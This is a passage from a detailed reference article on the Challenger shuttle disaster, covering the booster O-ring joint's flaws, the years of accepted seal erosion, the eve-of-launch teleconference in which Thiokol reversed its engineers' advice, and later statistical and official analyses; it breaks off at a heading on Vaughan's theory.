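# The Challenger disaster and the normalization of deviance

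## How did the booster seal fail, and what had earlier flights shown?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart over the Atlantic on January 28, 1986, 73 seconds after launching from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster, one of the two rockets that gave the shuttle most of its thrust at liftoff. Cameras recorded smoke at that joint within a second of ignition and a flame there at about 58 seconds. Salvage crews recovered pieces from both sides of the joint, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by William Rogers, found a burned hole about 30 inches wide at the point on the circumference where the flame had appeared. How the crew died is less certain. Kerwin (1986) concluded in NASA's *Challenger Crew Report* that the forces of the breakup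 were probably too weak to kill or seriously injure them, and that they possibly lost consciousness as the cabin lost pressure. The cabin hit the ocean about two minutes and 45 seconds after the breakup, at 207 miles per hour, an impact nobody could have survived.

The shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter that carried the crew, an external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the orbiter's engines, and two boosters. Morton Thiokol, whose rocket plant was in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Challenger's last mission, 51-L, was the shuttle program's twenty-fifth. By then both organisations had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals in the booster joints. The accident has become the standard example of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance, in which a group repeatedly redefines as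 acceptable something that departs from what it expected.

### The joint

Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders filled with solid propellant. The cylinders travelled to Florida by rail and crews assembled them at the launch site, so the joints between them were called field joints. At each joint, the bottom rim of the upper cylinder (the tang) slid into a U-shaped slot in the top rim of the cylinder below (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick and 12 feet across, sat in channels in the inner wall of the slot and pressed against the tang. The primary O-ring had to stop gas from the burning propellant from escaping, and the secondary was a backup. Workers packed the propellant side of the joint with asbestos-filled putty to keep the heat off the rubber.

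The seal needed pressure to close it. At ignition, gas inside the motor pushed the putty outward, compressing the air ahead of it, and that air pushed the primary O-ring across its channel and into the gap between tang and clevis. The O-ring had to move quickly because the same pressure was widening the gap. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, explained that the joint was three times as thick as the wall of the case, so under pressure the wall bowed outward while the joint resisted, and the joint opened a little (Feynman, 1987). Engineers call this joint rotation. For the joint that failed, the Commission calculated that the gap grew by about 0.029 inch at the primary O-ring and 0.017 inch at the secondary. It opened fastest 200 to 300 milliseconds after ignition and stopped widening by about 600 milliseconds.

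An O-ring that has not sealed in the first moments must spring back towards its round shape to follow the moving metal. Cold rubber does this slowly, and a compressed O-ring is five times as responsive at 75°F as at 30°F. On the morning of the launch, the air was at 36°F and the coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28°F. The fit was also unusually tight, because earlier use had stretched the segments slightly and left an average gap of 0.004 inch. At that gap, the O-ring pressed against three walls of its channel, so gas could not easily get behind it and push. The putty could also delay the pressure from reaching the ring by half a second or more.

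Investigators tested these conditions on small rigs. With a gap of 0.004 inch, the O-rings failed to seal at 25°F and did not seal consistently without blow-by (hot gas or soot getting past an O-ring before it has sealed) until the temperature reached 55°F. With a gap of 0.020 inch, they mostly sealed even at 25°F. The Commission acknowledged that the rigs did not reproduce a full-size joint, but the results fit its conclusion that the design was at fault because it was "unacceptably sensitive" to temperature, dimensions, materials, reuse, processing and the flexing of the vehicle. Cold alone is too simple an explanation. Challenger's other field joints were in much the same state, and nobody knows whether they also leaked.

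The first smoke left the joint 0.678 seconds after ignition. More puffs followed until about 2.5 seconds, at roughly three a second, close to the rate at which the whole vehicle flexed after leaving the pad. The Commission could not tell whether a small leak then continued unseen or whether aluminum oxide and other debris from the burning propellant plugged the gap until steering movements and high winds shook it loose. A flame appeared at about 58 seconds and grew into a steady jet that hit the external tank and the strut holding the bottom of the booster to it. Hydrogen was escaping from the tank by 65 seconds. At about 72 seconds the strut gave way, the booster swung round on its upper attachment and struck the tank, and the tank came apart. The burning of its hydrogen and oxygen looked like an explosion, but the orbiter broke up because the air loads at nearly twice the speed of sound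 exceeded what its structure could bear.

### What tests and flights had shown

Thiokol won the booster contract in 1973, largely on cost. It modelled its joint on that of the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. In the Titan joint, though, insulation fitted tightly against insulation and kept much of the pressure away from the single O-ring. Thiokol's joint had two O-rings, which had to take the pressure themselves with only putty in front of them. Its tang was also longer, to make room for the second ring, and so bent more easily.

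Four years before the first shuttle flight, Thiokol tested the strength of a motor case's steel by filling the case with water and raising the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. Engineers also fitted instruments between the O-rings. The joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch under pressure, although they had calculated that it would close. The company did not believe the opening would cause significant trouble and scheduled no further tests of it.

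At Marshall, by contrast, engineer Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and he recommended a new tang. John Miller, chief of Marshall's solid motor branch, signed two memos that Ray had written and sent them to superiors in January 1978 and January 1979. In the first, Miller called proper sealing "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". In the second, he objected that joint rotation could lift the secondary O-ring completely off its sealing surface. The Presidential Commission found no reply to him, and Thiokol apparently never received the memos. Ray also took the data to a seal manufacturer, whose staff thought the O-ring was being used beyond its intended purpose and suggested a different type of seal. NASA and Thiokol tightened the fit with larger O-rings and thicker shims but kept the joint design.

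Neither Thiokol nor Marshall expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inch into a primary O-ring. Engineers call this damage erosion, and it was the deepest ever found on a field joint recovered from flight. Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, and no one raised it at the flight readiness review for the next mission. Each flight was certified through this review, which was a series of meetings. Thiokol briefed Marshall, Marshall's managers briefed the shuttle program office at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and the last meeting was at NASA headquarters level.

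NASA also graded parts by the consequences of their failure. In 1980 it graded the joint Criticality 1R. The R stood for redundant, meaning that the secondary O-ring would hold if the primary did not. In the same entry, NASA warned that nobody could verify this once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. Tests in 1982 finally persuaded Marshall's managers to accept Ray's view, and on December 17 they changed the grade to Criticality 1, which meant that the part had no backup and its failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew.

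Under its new grade, the joint violated NASA's rule that such a system must be able to survive a failure. To keep flying, the agency needed a waiver, which is formal permission to fly without meeting a stated requirement. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other NASA officials indicated to the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

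After the joint lost its 1R grade, people still thought of it much as before. Glynn Lunney, who had managed the program at Johnson, testified that he had counted on two working seals except where manufacturing tolerances added up badly. The official list contained no such exception. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for keeping the joint, said he had hoped that test data would restore the 1R grade, and some papers at Thiokol and Marshall still listed it long after the change. The matter was also unsettled, since Thiokol and Marshall disagreed about how far the joint opened, and the test meant to resolve the disagreement did not finish until after the accident.

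Damage became common in 1984. Flight 41-B, in February, returned with O-ring erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, where the rocket's nozzle meets the motor case. Thiokol attributed the erosion to jets of gas passing through holes in the putty, and calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), far above the motor's pressure. Based on these two figures, which left a margin of 0.005 inch, NASA accepted that the next flight might also have erosion.

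Some of the holes came from a safety check. After assembly, technicians pumped air into the space between the two O-rings to see whether they held. At low pressure the putty could mask a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure in steps, and the higher pressure blew more holes. The Commission set the damage beside the pressure of the check:

| Pressure of leak check | Flights with damage to a field joint | Flights with damage to a nozzle joint |
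|---|---|---|
| 50 psi | 14% of 7 | 12% of 8 |
| 100 psi | 0% of 2 | 56% of 8 |
| 200 psi | 56% of 15 | 88% of 8 |

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed at the hearings that the check could cause the erosion and that this had concerned him. The check was of little use if putty could mask a leak, and the holes in the putty also let pressure reach the O-ring promptly, but NASA was now causing some of the damage it was coming to accept.

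The worst result before Challenger came from a nozzle joint on flight 51-B, which flew in April 1985. When Thiokol took the joint apart in June, it found that the primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inch, nearly double the predicted maximum of 0.090 inch, and had never sealed. The secondary O-ring had eroded by 0.032 inch but held. Mulloy argued that the prediction applied only to rings that seal. He believed that this one had been bad from the start and that a leak check at 100 psi had missed it. NASA raised the check on nozzle joints to 200 psi, the pressure already in use on field joints.

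Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the stronger check guaranteed a ring capable of sealing. But the check could only catch a ring that was faulty at assembly, not a sound ring that sealed too late, which is probably what happened on Challenger.

In July 1985 Mulloy and Marshall's problem committee imposed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint, but not on the field joint. A launch constraint was a recorded problem that had to be resolved or formally justified before the next flight. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that a constraint required him to show at each review that the latest damage was within past experience. He therefore understood a waiver to be part of the procedure rather than a way around it,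 as Vaughan later did. Mulloy's superiors at Johnson and at headquarters apparently did not know about the constraint, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report it.

Challenger flew without a waiver on record. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed marking the erosion problems closed in the tracking system, although it had no fix. When Rogers asked why, Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the proposal, answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The request had come from Marshall. Mulloy testified that he rejected the proposal, but the staff who kept the system marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch.

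In July 1985 Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that a field joint might fail as the nozzle joint had, and that this could kill a crew. In August the company set up a task force to work on a new seal, and it soon had 43 possible designs for the field joint alone. On August 19 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the whole history of seal erosion. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" but advised that it was safe to continue flying.

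### Feynman's argument

Feynman noticed those two statements on one page and asked what analysis supported the second. At a public hearing in February 1986, he took a piece of O-ring rubber out of NASA's model of the joint, squeezed it in a clamp, cooled it in a glass of ice water, and showed that it had lost its resilience. He later admitted that he had tried the experiment in private that morning, and credited the idea to Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, who had telephoned to ask how cold affects rubber. NASA had already sent Feynman data on how the rubber recovered over hours, but in the joint it had only fractions of a second to recover. The evidence on whether a joint would seal came from the test rigs, not from his demonstration.

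Feynman made his fuller case in an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He began by noting that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The record of earlier solid rockets suggested a much higher risk, with 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care could bring the rate a little under 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had no crews, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

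Engineers and managers also disagreed about the risk from the shuttle's main engines. Feynman asked three engineers and a manager at Marshall to write down the chance that the engines would fail on a flight. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200, while the manager, when pressed, said 1 in 100,000. Feynman found an exception to the relaxed standards in the flight software, which was still checked rigorously.

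Managers were confident partly because they believed the O-rings had a safety margin. On one earlier flight, 51-C, erosion had reached a third of the O-ring's radius, while in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman disagreed, comparing the seal to a bridge designed to bear three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design allowed for no cracks. The O-rings likewise were not designed to erode, and nobody understood the process well enough to say why the erosion had stopped at a third.

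Thiokol's mathematical model of erosion was a curve fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points were as high as double the curve's values and others as low as half, so erosion of twice the prediction was to be expected from that cause alone. Mulloy told the Commission that he had a margin of two and a half, since a ring with 0.125 inch missing had sealed and the worst field joint had lost 0.053 inch. The Commission's executive director, Alton Keel, reminded him that the reviews had earlier relied on 0.090 inch against 0.095, a margin of about five percent.

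The managers also relied on the flight record, because shuttles had flown with eroded seals and returned safely. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The following calculation is this reference's own. If every flight carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This is 79 percent at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and 99.98 percent at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights are thus unsurprising on either estimate, and only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' as on the engineers'. The 95 percent upper bound on the risk, which solves (1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, is about 12 percent per flight. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to lower that bound to 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to lower it to 1 in 100,000.

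The comparison with Russian roulette is slightly unfair to the managers. A roulette player already knows the odds and learns nothing about them by surviving a turn, whereas each safe flight was some evidence that the risk was not extremely high. But the managers had far better evidence in the O-rings, which came back with damage that the designers had not expected and that varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody fully understood.

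The shuttle's later record supports the engineers' estimate. *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk*, a 2004 Space.com article, cites a NASA manager's count of two losses in 113 flights, the second being Columbia in 2003. The fleet flew 22 more times without a loss before retiring in 2011, for a final record of two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk were a steady 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be about 39 percent. At 1 in 100,000, it would be about one in a million. The risk was not really steady, since NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, but the two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, so a rough comparison is enough.

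## Why did Thiokol withdraw its advice not to launch?

Thiokol's advice on the eve of the launch rested mainly on one earlier flight. Mission 51-C took off on January 24, 1985, after an exceptionally cold spell in Florida. The air had warmed to 64°F by launch, but Thiokol calculated that the O-rings were still at 53°F, colder than on any other flight. Hot gas got past the primary O-ring in a field joint on each booster and blackened the grease behind it, along 80 degrees of the circumference on the left booster and 110 degrees on the right. On the right booster the heat also reached the secondary O-ring, which had never happened before. Two weeks later Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this blow-by more likely and that the next flight might show the same damage, but that the risk was acceptable. Marshall's briefing ran to 18 pages, but the Presidential Commission found that headquarters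 received one page, which did not mention temperature.

Arnold Thompson, who worked with Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol, then tested how quickly cold rubber recovers its shape. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) describe the method. Thompson squeezed an O-ring by 0.040 inch between two metal plates, brought everything to a set temperature, and pulled the plates 0.030 inch apart, somewhat more slowly than the joint opened in flight. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when he stopped the test.

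### The evening of January 27

High winds forced NASA to call off Challenger's launch on January 27, and managers rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Temperatures were forecast to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the Presidential Commission's report, reconstructs what happened next from testimony. Early in the afternoon, a Marshall manager, Lawrence Wear, asked a Thiokol representative whether the cold worried the company, and the representative telephoned Utah. Robert Ebeling, who managed final assembly of the motors there, called the engineers together at about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time. They agreed, he recalled, that the launch would be "way below our data base". Ebeling then telephoned Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project and was in Florida for the launch. McDonald obtained a forecast of 26°F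 for launch time. He asked that Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, take part in the decision, because he wanted the engineers, not the program managers, to make it.

On the first conference call, which began at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or later. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and recommended warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program at Johnson. But Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into and decided not to tell Aldrich.

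By the second call, at about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol had faxed its charts, some of them handwritten, to Marshall and Kennedy. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the O-rings and thicken the grease, so the primary O-ring would take longer to seal. By the time the primary failed, the joint might have opened too far for the secondary to take over. He later compared sealing the gap with cold rubber to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he could not, and knew only that the launch was moving "away from goodness". Another participant pointed out that flight 61-A, in October 1985, had come back with soot behind its O-rings even though they had been at 75°F. Lund closed the presentation by recommending that Challenger not fly with its O-rings below 53°F.

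Mulloy turned to Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who normally gave him recommendations. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then argued that NASA had accepted since 1982 that it was flying with one effective seal, and that Thiokol's data did not change the case for doing so. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, agreed. He added that if gas got past a slow primary O-ring, the secondary would still be in position to stop it. Boisjoly, Lund and Mason remembered Hardy saying he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Hardy recalled saying "somewhat appalled" and said he had been referring to Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. He also said he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

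Mulloy objected to the proposed rule as well as the reasoning behind it. NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He was objecting to this when he made his most quoted remark, asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Mulloy acknowledged that he might have used some of those words but doubted that anyone outside the room at Kennedy had heard them.

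Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to confer, and the private caucus in Utah lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior manager there, said management had to make a decision. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the two flights and gave up for the same reason. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favor of launching, before or during the caucus. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers present agreed to recommend launch.

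Thiokol's managers gave two main reasons: an O-ring could lose about three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far and still seal, and if the primary did not seal, the secondary would. But NASA had stopped officially counting the secondary as a backup in 1982. When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In the signed fax, Kilminster conceded that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but he described the temperature data as inconclusive.

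### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly told the Commission that a colleague had best summed up the meeting: the engineers had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". In an ordinary flight readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Lund, who unlike Boisjoly had changed his vote, gave much the same account. He said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to Marshall, and that he realized only days later that the roles had switched that evening. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that Boisjoly could not have proved that all the joints would fail, since five of them did not.

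The managers remembered a more ordinary meeting. Mason and Lund recalled the final discussion as unemotional and rational, a judgment call on facts that engineers interpreted differently. Mason said that Hardy's remark had made little difference to him, and that such comments probably affected the engineers more than managers, who were used to them. Hardy thought the questions were no sharper than those at many earlier reviews, and Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider. Just before the caucus, McDonald himself asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point about the secondary O-ring, and Hardy took this request as support for launching. There was some doubt even among Thiokol's engineers about how unusual the call had been. Brian Russell, whom Robison and colleagues quote, said it had felt to him very much like a flight readiness review.

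The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". The Commission inferred that motive, and Mason's testimony is evidence against it. Lund's testimony is better evidence that the burden of proof had been reversed, because it reflected badly on him. He said that Mulloy and Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, and that he then looked for proof of failure and didn't find it. He did not say that anyone had shown the engineers to be wrong.

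During the caucus, McDonald objected that, as he understood it, the motor was qualified for use only between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so large a mass of propellant would stay warm for hours even at 100 below zero while the joints froze. He told the Commission that he could see why NASA questioned Thiokol's 53°F minimum, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F. After the call he argued again for a delay, citing the O-rings, ice on the launch pad and rough seas for the ships that recovered the boosters. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich that night about the ships and also discussed the ice, but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director, James Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F advice.

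### How good was the evidence about cold?

Flight 61-A had leaked gas in warm weather, which seemed to weaken the engineers' evidence from 51-C, a cold flight. Boisjoly answered that 51-C had leaked more gas, because its soot was jet black and covered far more of the joint than the soot from 61-A, which was light gray and covered only 30 to 40 degrees of arc. This is a reasonable reading, but it rests on only two flights.

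The bench tests were also hard to interpret. If an O-ring at 75°F really lost contact for 2.4 seconds, nearly every flight should have leaked, because the joint finished opening in about 0.6 seconds. Yet most warm flights had no damage in the field joints. Robison and colleagues suggest that the real joints may have done better because hot gas pushed the ring into the gap, which did not happen with Thompson's plates. Thiokol had also fired four motors on the ground with O-rings at 47 to 50°F and found no blow-by. These firings were in some ways harder on the joints than a launch, since the motors lay on their sides. But technicians had smoothed the putty beforehand, which made the firings easier on the joints, as Arthur Walker, a physicist on the Commission, brought out when he questioned Mulloy. Mulloy's coldest evidence came from two tests in which an O-ring at 30°F sealed in time under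 gas pressure. Those tests used a full-size O-ring and groove, but not an actual joint.

The most useful evidence was the record of all the earlier flights, including those that came back undamaged. The Presidential Commission found that managers had compared only the flights with damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53 and 75°F. Adding the undamaged flights makes the comparison look very different. The following calculation is this reference's own, from the Commission's joint-by-joint table. Before Challenger, NASA recovered the boosters from 23 flights. Seven of these had damage to a field joint, including all four flights at 63°F or below. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be damaged would be about 0.004. This is the number of ways to choose four flights from seven, divided by the number of ways to choose four from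 23, or 35/8,855.

The leak check is a possible confounder, because all four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 psi. The second row of the table therefore includes only flights checked at that pressure. Flight 41-C is a borderline case because its O-ring showed signs of heat but no erosion or blow-by. The last two rows count it as undamaged.

| Flights compared | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above | One-sided exact *p* |
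|---|---|---|---|
| All with recovered boosters | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 0.004 |
| Leak-checked at 200 psi | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 0.011 |
| All, with 41-C undamaged | 3 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 0.040 |
| 200 psi, with 41-C undamaged | 3 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 0.077 |

(The Commission counted 20 warm flights, apparently including one whose boosters sank. It also wrote that over half of the flights checked at 200 psi had damage to a field joint, but its own table shows six of 15.)

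The association is fairly strong, but these p-values overstate it. The cut-off between 63 and 66°F was chosen after the fact, at the point that best separates the groups, and one borderline flight changes the result considerably. The record supports the claim that cold made damage more likely. But it contains no flight anywhere near 31°F, the joint temperature predicted for Challenger, and it is not enough on its own to estimate how likely a cold joint was to fail completely.

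### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the graphic display of data, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right theory but displayed it badly. By his count, their 13 charts left out 92 percent of the temperature data. No chart showed temperature and damage together, and the charts omitted the undamaged flights. They also emphasized blow-by, which made 61-A look like a counter-example. If the engineers had emphasized erosion instead, 61-A would not have been one, because its field joints had none. Tufte drew the scatterplot he thought they should have shown, giving each flight a damage score weighted by severity. Flight 51-C scored 11 and 61-A scored 4. He wrote that with such a chart, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

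Robison and colleagues reply that Tufte misjudged both what the engineers knew and what they were arguing. The engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, 51-C and 61-A. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures of the other flights, but he never received them. The engineers' main worry was that an O-ring would not seal at all, and the sign of that was blow-by, not erosion.

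They also explain why the argument against launching below 53°F looked weak. The engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the cause of the blow-by. NASA had decided in August to keep flying, so the engineers instead asked it not to launch at temperatures outside its experience. Blow-by at 75°F supported their view that the seal was unreliable at any temperature, but it weakened the narrower argument they made that night about cold.

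Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this paper, and its charge that Tufte mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures appears to be mistaken, since the Commission's table labels the same kind of figures joint temperatures. The paper is more convincing on what the engineers could have done in an afternoon. Tufte is right about what the complete record shows, but Thiokol or NASA should have compiled it in the year after 51-C, and neither did. His confidence that the chart would have stopped the launch is less convincing. It would have shown that damage was very likely in the cold, but Mulloy and Hardy already accepted damage and were relying on the O-rings to seal despite it.

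In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley tried to estimate the chance of an actual failure. The introduction to their article, which Cherry reprints for students in *Challenger*, includes a plot of only the flights with damage. The plot is roughly U-shaped, with the most incidents at the cold end and a rise at the warm end. They write that it played an important part in the teleconference. That is hard to reconcile with charts that gave O-ring temperatures for only two flights, though it may fairly describe how people reasoned. Cherry wonders whether the incomplete plot would have led to the right answer if flight 61-A had damaged one O-ring instead of two.

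Dalal and his co-authors used data from all 23 flights to fit a logistic regression, a curve that relates the probability of damage to temperature. They found strong evidence that temperature affected damage, and estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F was at least 13 percent. Waiting for 60°F would have lowered it to about 2 percent.

The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, published by the National Research Council in 1988, contains a similar calculation that shows where such numbers come from. With *t* for the joint temperature in °F and *p* for the probability that a primary O-ring erodes, the fitted curve at a leak-check pressure of 200 psi was

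ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = 8.3 − 0.17*t*

At 31°F the regression gives *p* = 0.95 for each joint. It uses every temperature, so it needs no cut-off, and its 90 percent interval for the temperature effect excludes zero. Leak-check pressure had no significant effect once temperature was in the model. The committee found this curious because the Presidential Commission had blamed the pressure for some of the erosion.

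Erosion alone would not destroy a shuttle. The committee multiplied 0.95 by the observed frequency of blow-by given erosion (0.292) and the observed frequency of damage to the secondary O-ring given both (0.286, from two cases in seven), which gives about 0.08 per joint. It had no data on the probability that a damaged secondary O-ring would fail, because none had ever failed in flight, so it left this number open. If it was one in four, the 90 percent interval for the probability of losing at least one of the six field joints ran from about 1 to 12 percent. Boisjoly had called the secondary seal's chances a "jump ball" in July 1985. Using one half instead gives about a 21 percent probability of losing at least one joint, by this reference's own calculation.

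The weak point in all of these estimates is how far they extrapolate from the data. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the step from flights at 53 to 81°F down to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". The formula for a logistic curve makes it keep rising as the temperature falls, but no flight had tested whether the joint behaved that way below 53°F. Even for simple erosion, the committee's 90 percent interval at 31°F ran from about 0.5 to 1.0, and the committee offered the whole exercise only to illustrate a method. An estimate of 13 percent is therefore much less certain than it sounds. The engineers' advice did not depend on this estimate, however. They had recommended staying within past experience because they did not know what would happen outside it, and the wide intervals support that reasoning.

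### Boisjoly and McDonald after the hearings

The Commission learned of Thiokol's original advice early in its work partly because McDonald spoke up, unasked, at a closed hearing in February 1986. He and Boisjoly later testified against their employer's account, and Boisjoly gave the Commission copies of his memos. Thiokol then moved McDonald to lesser duties and kept Boisjoly away from NASA and from the redesign of the joint. Rogers rebuked the company when the two men described this at a hearing in May. Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts for punishing them.

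Thiokol relented and put McDonald in charge of redesigning the booster joints. He stayed with the company and later became a vice president. Boisjoly, who suffered from post-traumatic stress and felt shunned by colleagues, went on leave in the summer of 1986 and did not return. He sued Thiokol, and a federal court in Utah dismissed his claims in 1988. That year the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He spent much of the rest of his career lecturing on engineering ethics.

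## Why did capable organisations keep accepting the damage?

### The two official investigations

Four senior officials told the Presidential Commission that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch: Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA headquarters; Arnold Aldrich at Johnson; the director of the Kennedy Space Center; and the launch director. Moore and Aldrich had also certified the flight two weeks earlier without knowing of the launch constraint or Mulloy's six waivers. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had first advised against it. He did not pass this on because he had also seen the company's signed recommendation to go ahead. The Commission concluded that these officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. It criticized Marshall's managers for trying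 to resolve serious problems among themselves instead of reporting them.

NASA's safety staff should also have passed on the information. No witness mentioned them in many hours of testimony, and nobody had thought to invite any of them to the teleconference. The Presidential Commission found that the headquarters office responsible for safety had 20 people, one of whom spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance, Wiley Bunn, reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. Bunn said that when the figures on O-ring damage are assembled, "the data just jumps off the page at you", but he agreed that his office had the figures and had never assembled them.

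The reporting rules had also changed. Until 1983, Marshall had to report every problem with flight-critical hardware to the program office at Johnson. Johnson's safety director then proposed limiting the requirement to parts that several projects shared and to the places where their hardware met. He later said the old requirement was unproductive once the shuttle had become "operational". None of Marshall's monthly problem lists for 1984 and 1985 went to the program's managers.

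The Commission's other main concern was the schedule. NASA had promised a routine and economical vehicle, which meant flying often. It flew nine missions in 1985 and projected 24 a year by 1990, but the Commission found that even nine had strained the system. Technicians preparing Challenger took 45 of about 300 required parts from other orbiters, and some contract workers at Kennedy worked 72 hours a week or more. Flights came so close together that NASA held Challenger's final readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and found erosion in a field joint. However, the Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch on January 28. It rejected a rumor that the White House wanted a live link to the crew during the State of the Union address.

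The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) accepted most of these findings but disagreed about which mattered most. The committee thought the fundamental problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top NASA and contractor personnel. Managers at every level of the shuttle program, including headquarters, had received information about the joints. Nobody had suggested grounding the fleet, and NASA had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month program of corrections.

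The committee was also harsher about the schedule. It found that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". It added that the committee itself, Congress and the administration "have played a contributing role in creating this pressure". This admission carries some weight because the committee, which had authorized the shuttle's funds, was criticizing its own conduct.

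The two investigations disagreed about whether better communication would have helped, and Moore's testimony gives some support to both views. At a review in July 1985 he learned that both O-rings in a nozzle joint had eroded on flight 51-B, so headquarters knew about the damage. But he also heard that a stronger leak check would reduce or eliminate the erosion. Nobody told him that NASA had already used the stronger check on four nozzle joints and that all four had eroded. He was misled about how serious the damage was, though the Commission did not think that anyone had deceived him on purpose. That leaves the question of why the people who briefed him thought the damage was acceptable.

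### Vaughan's theory

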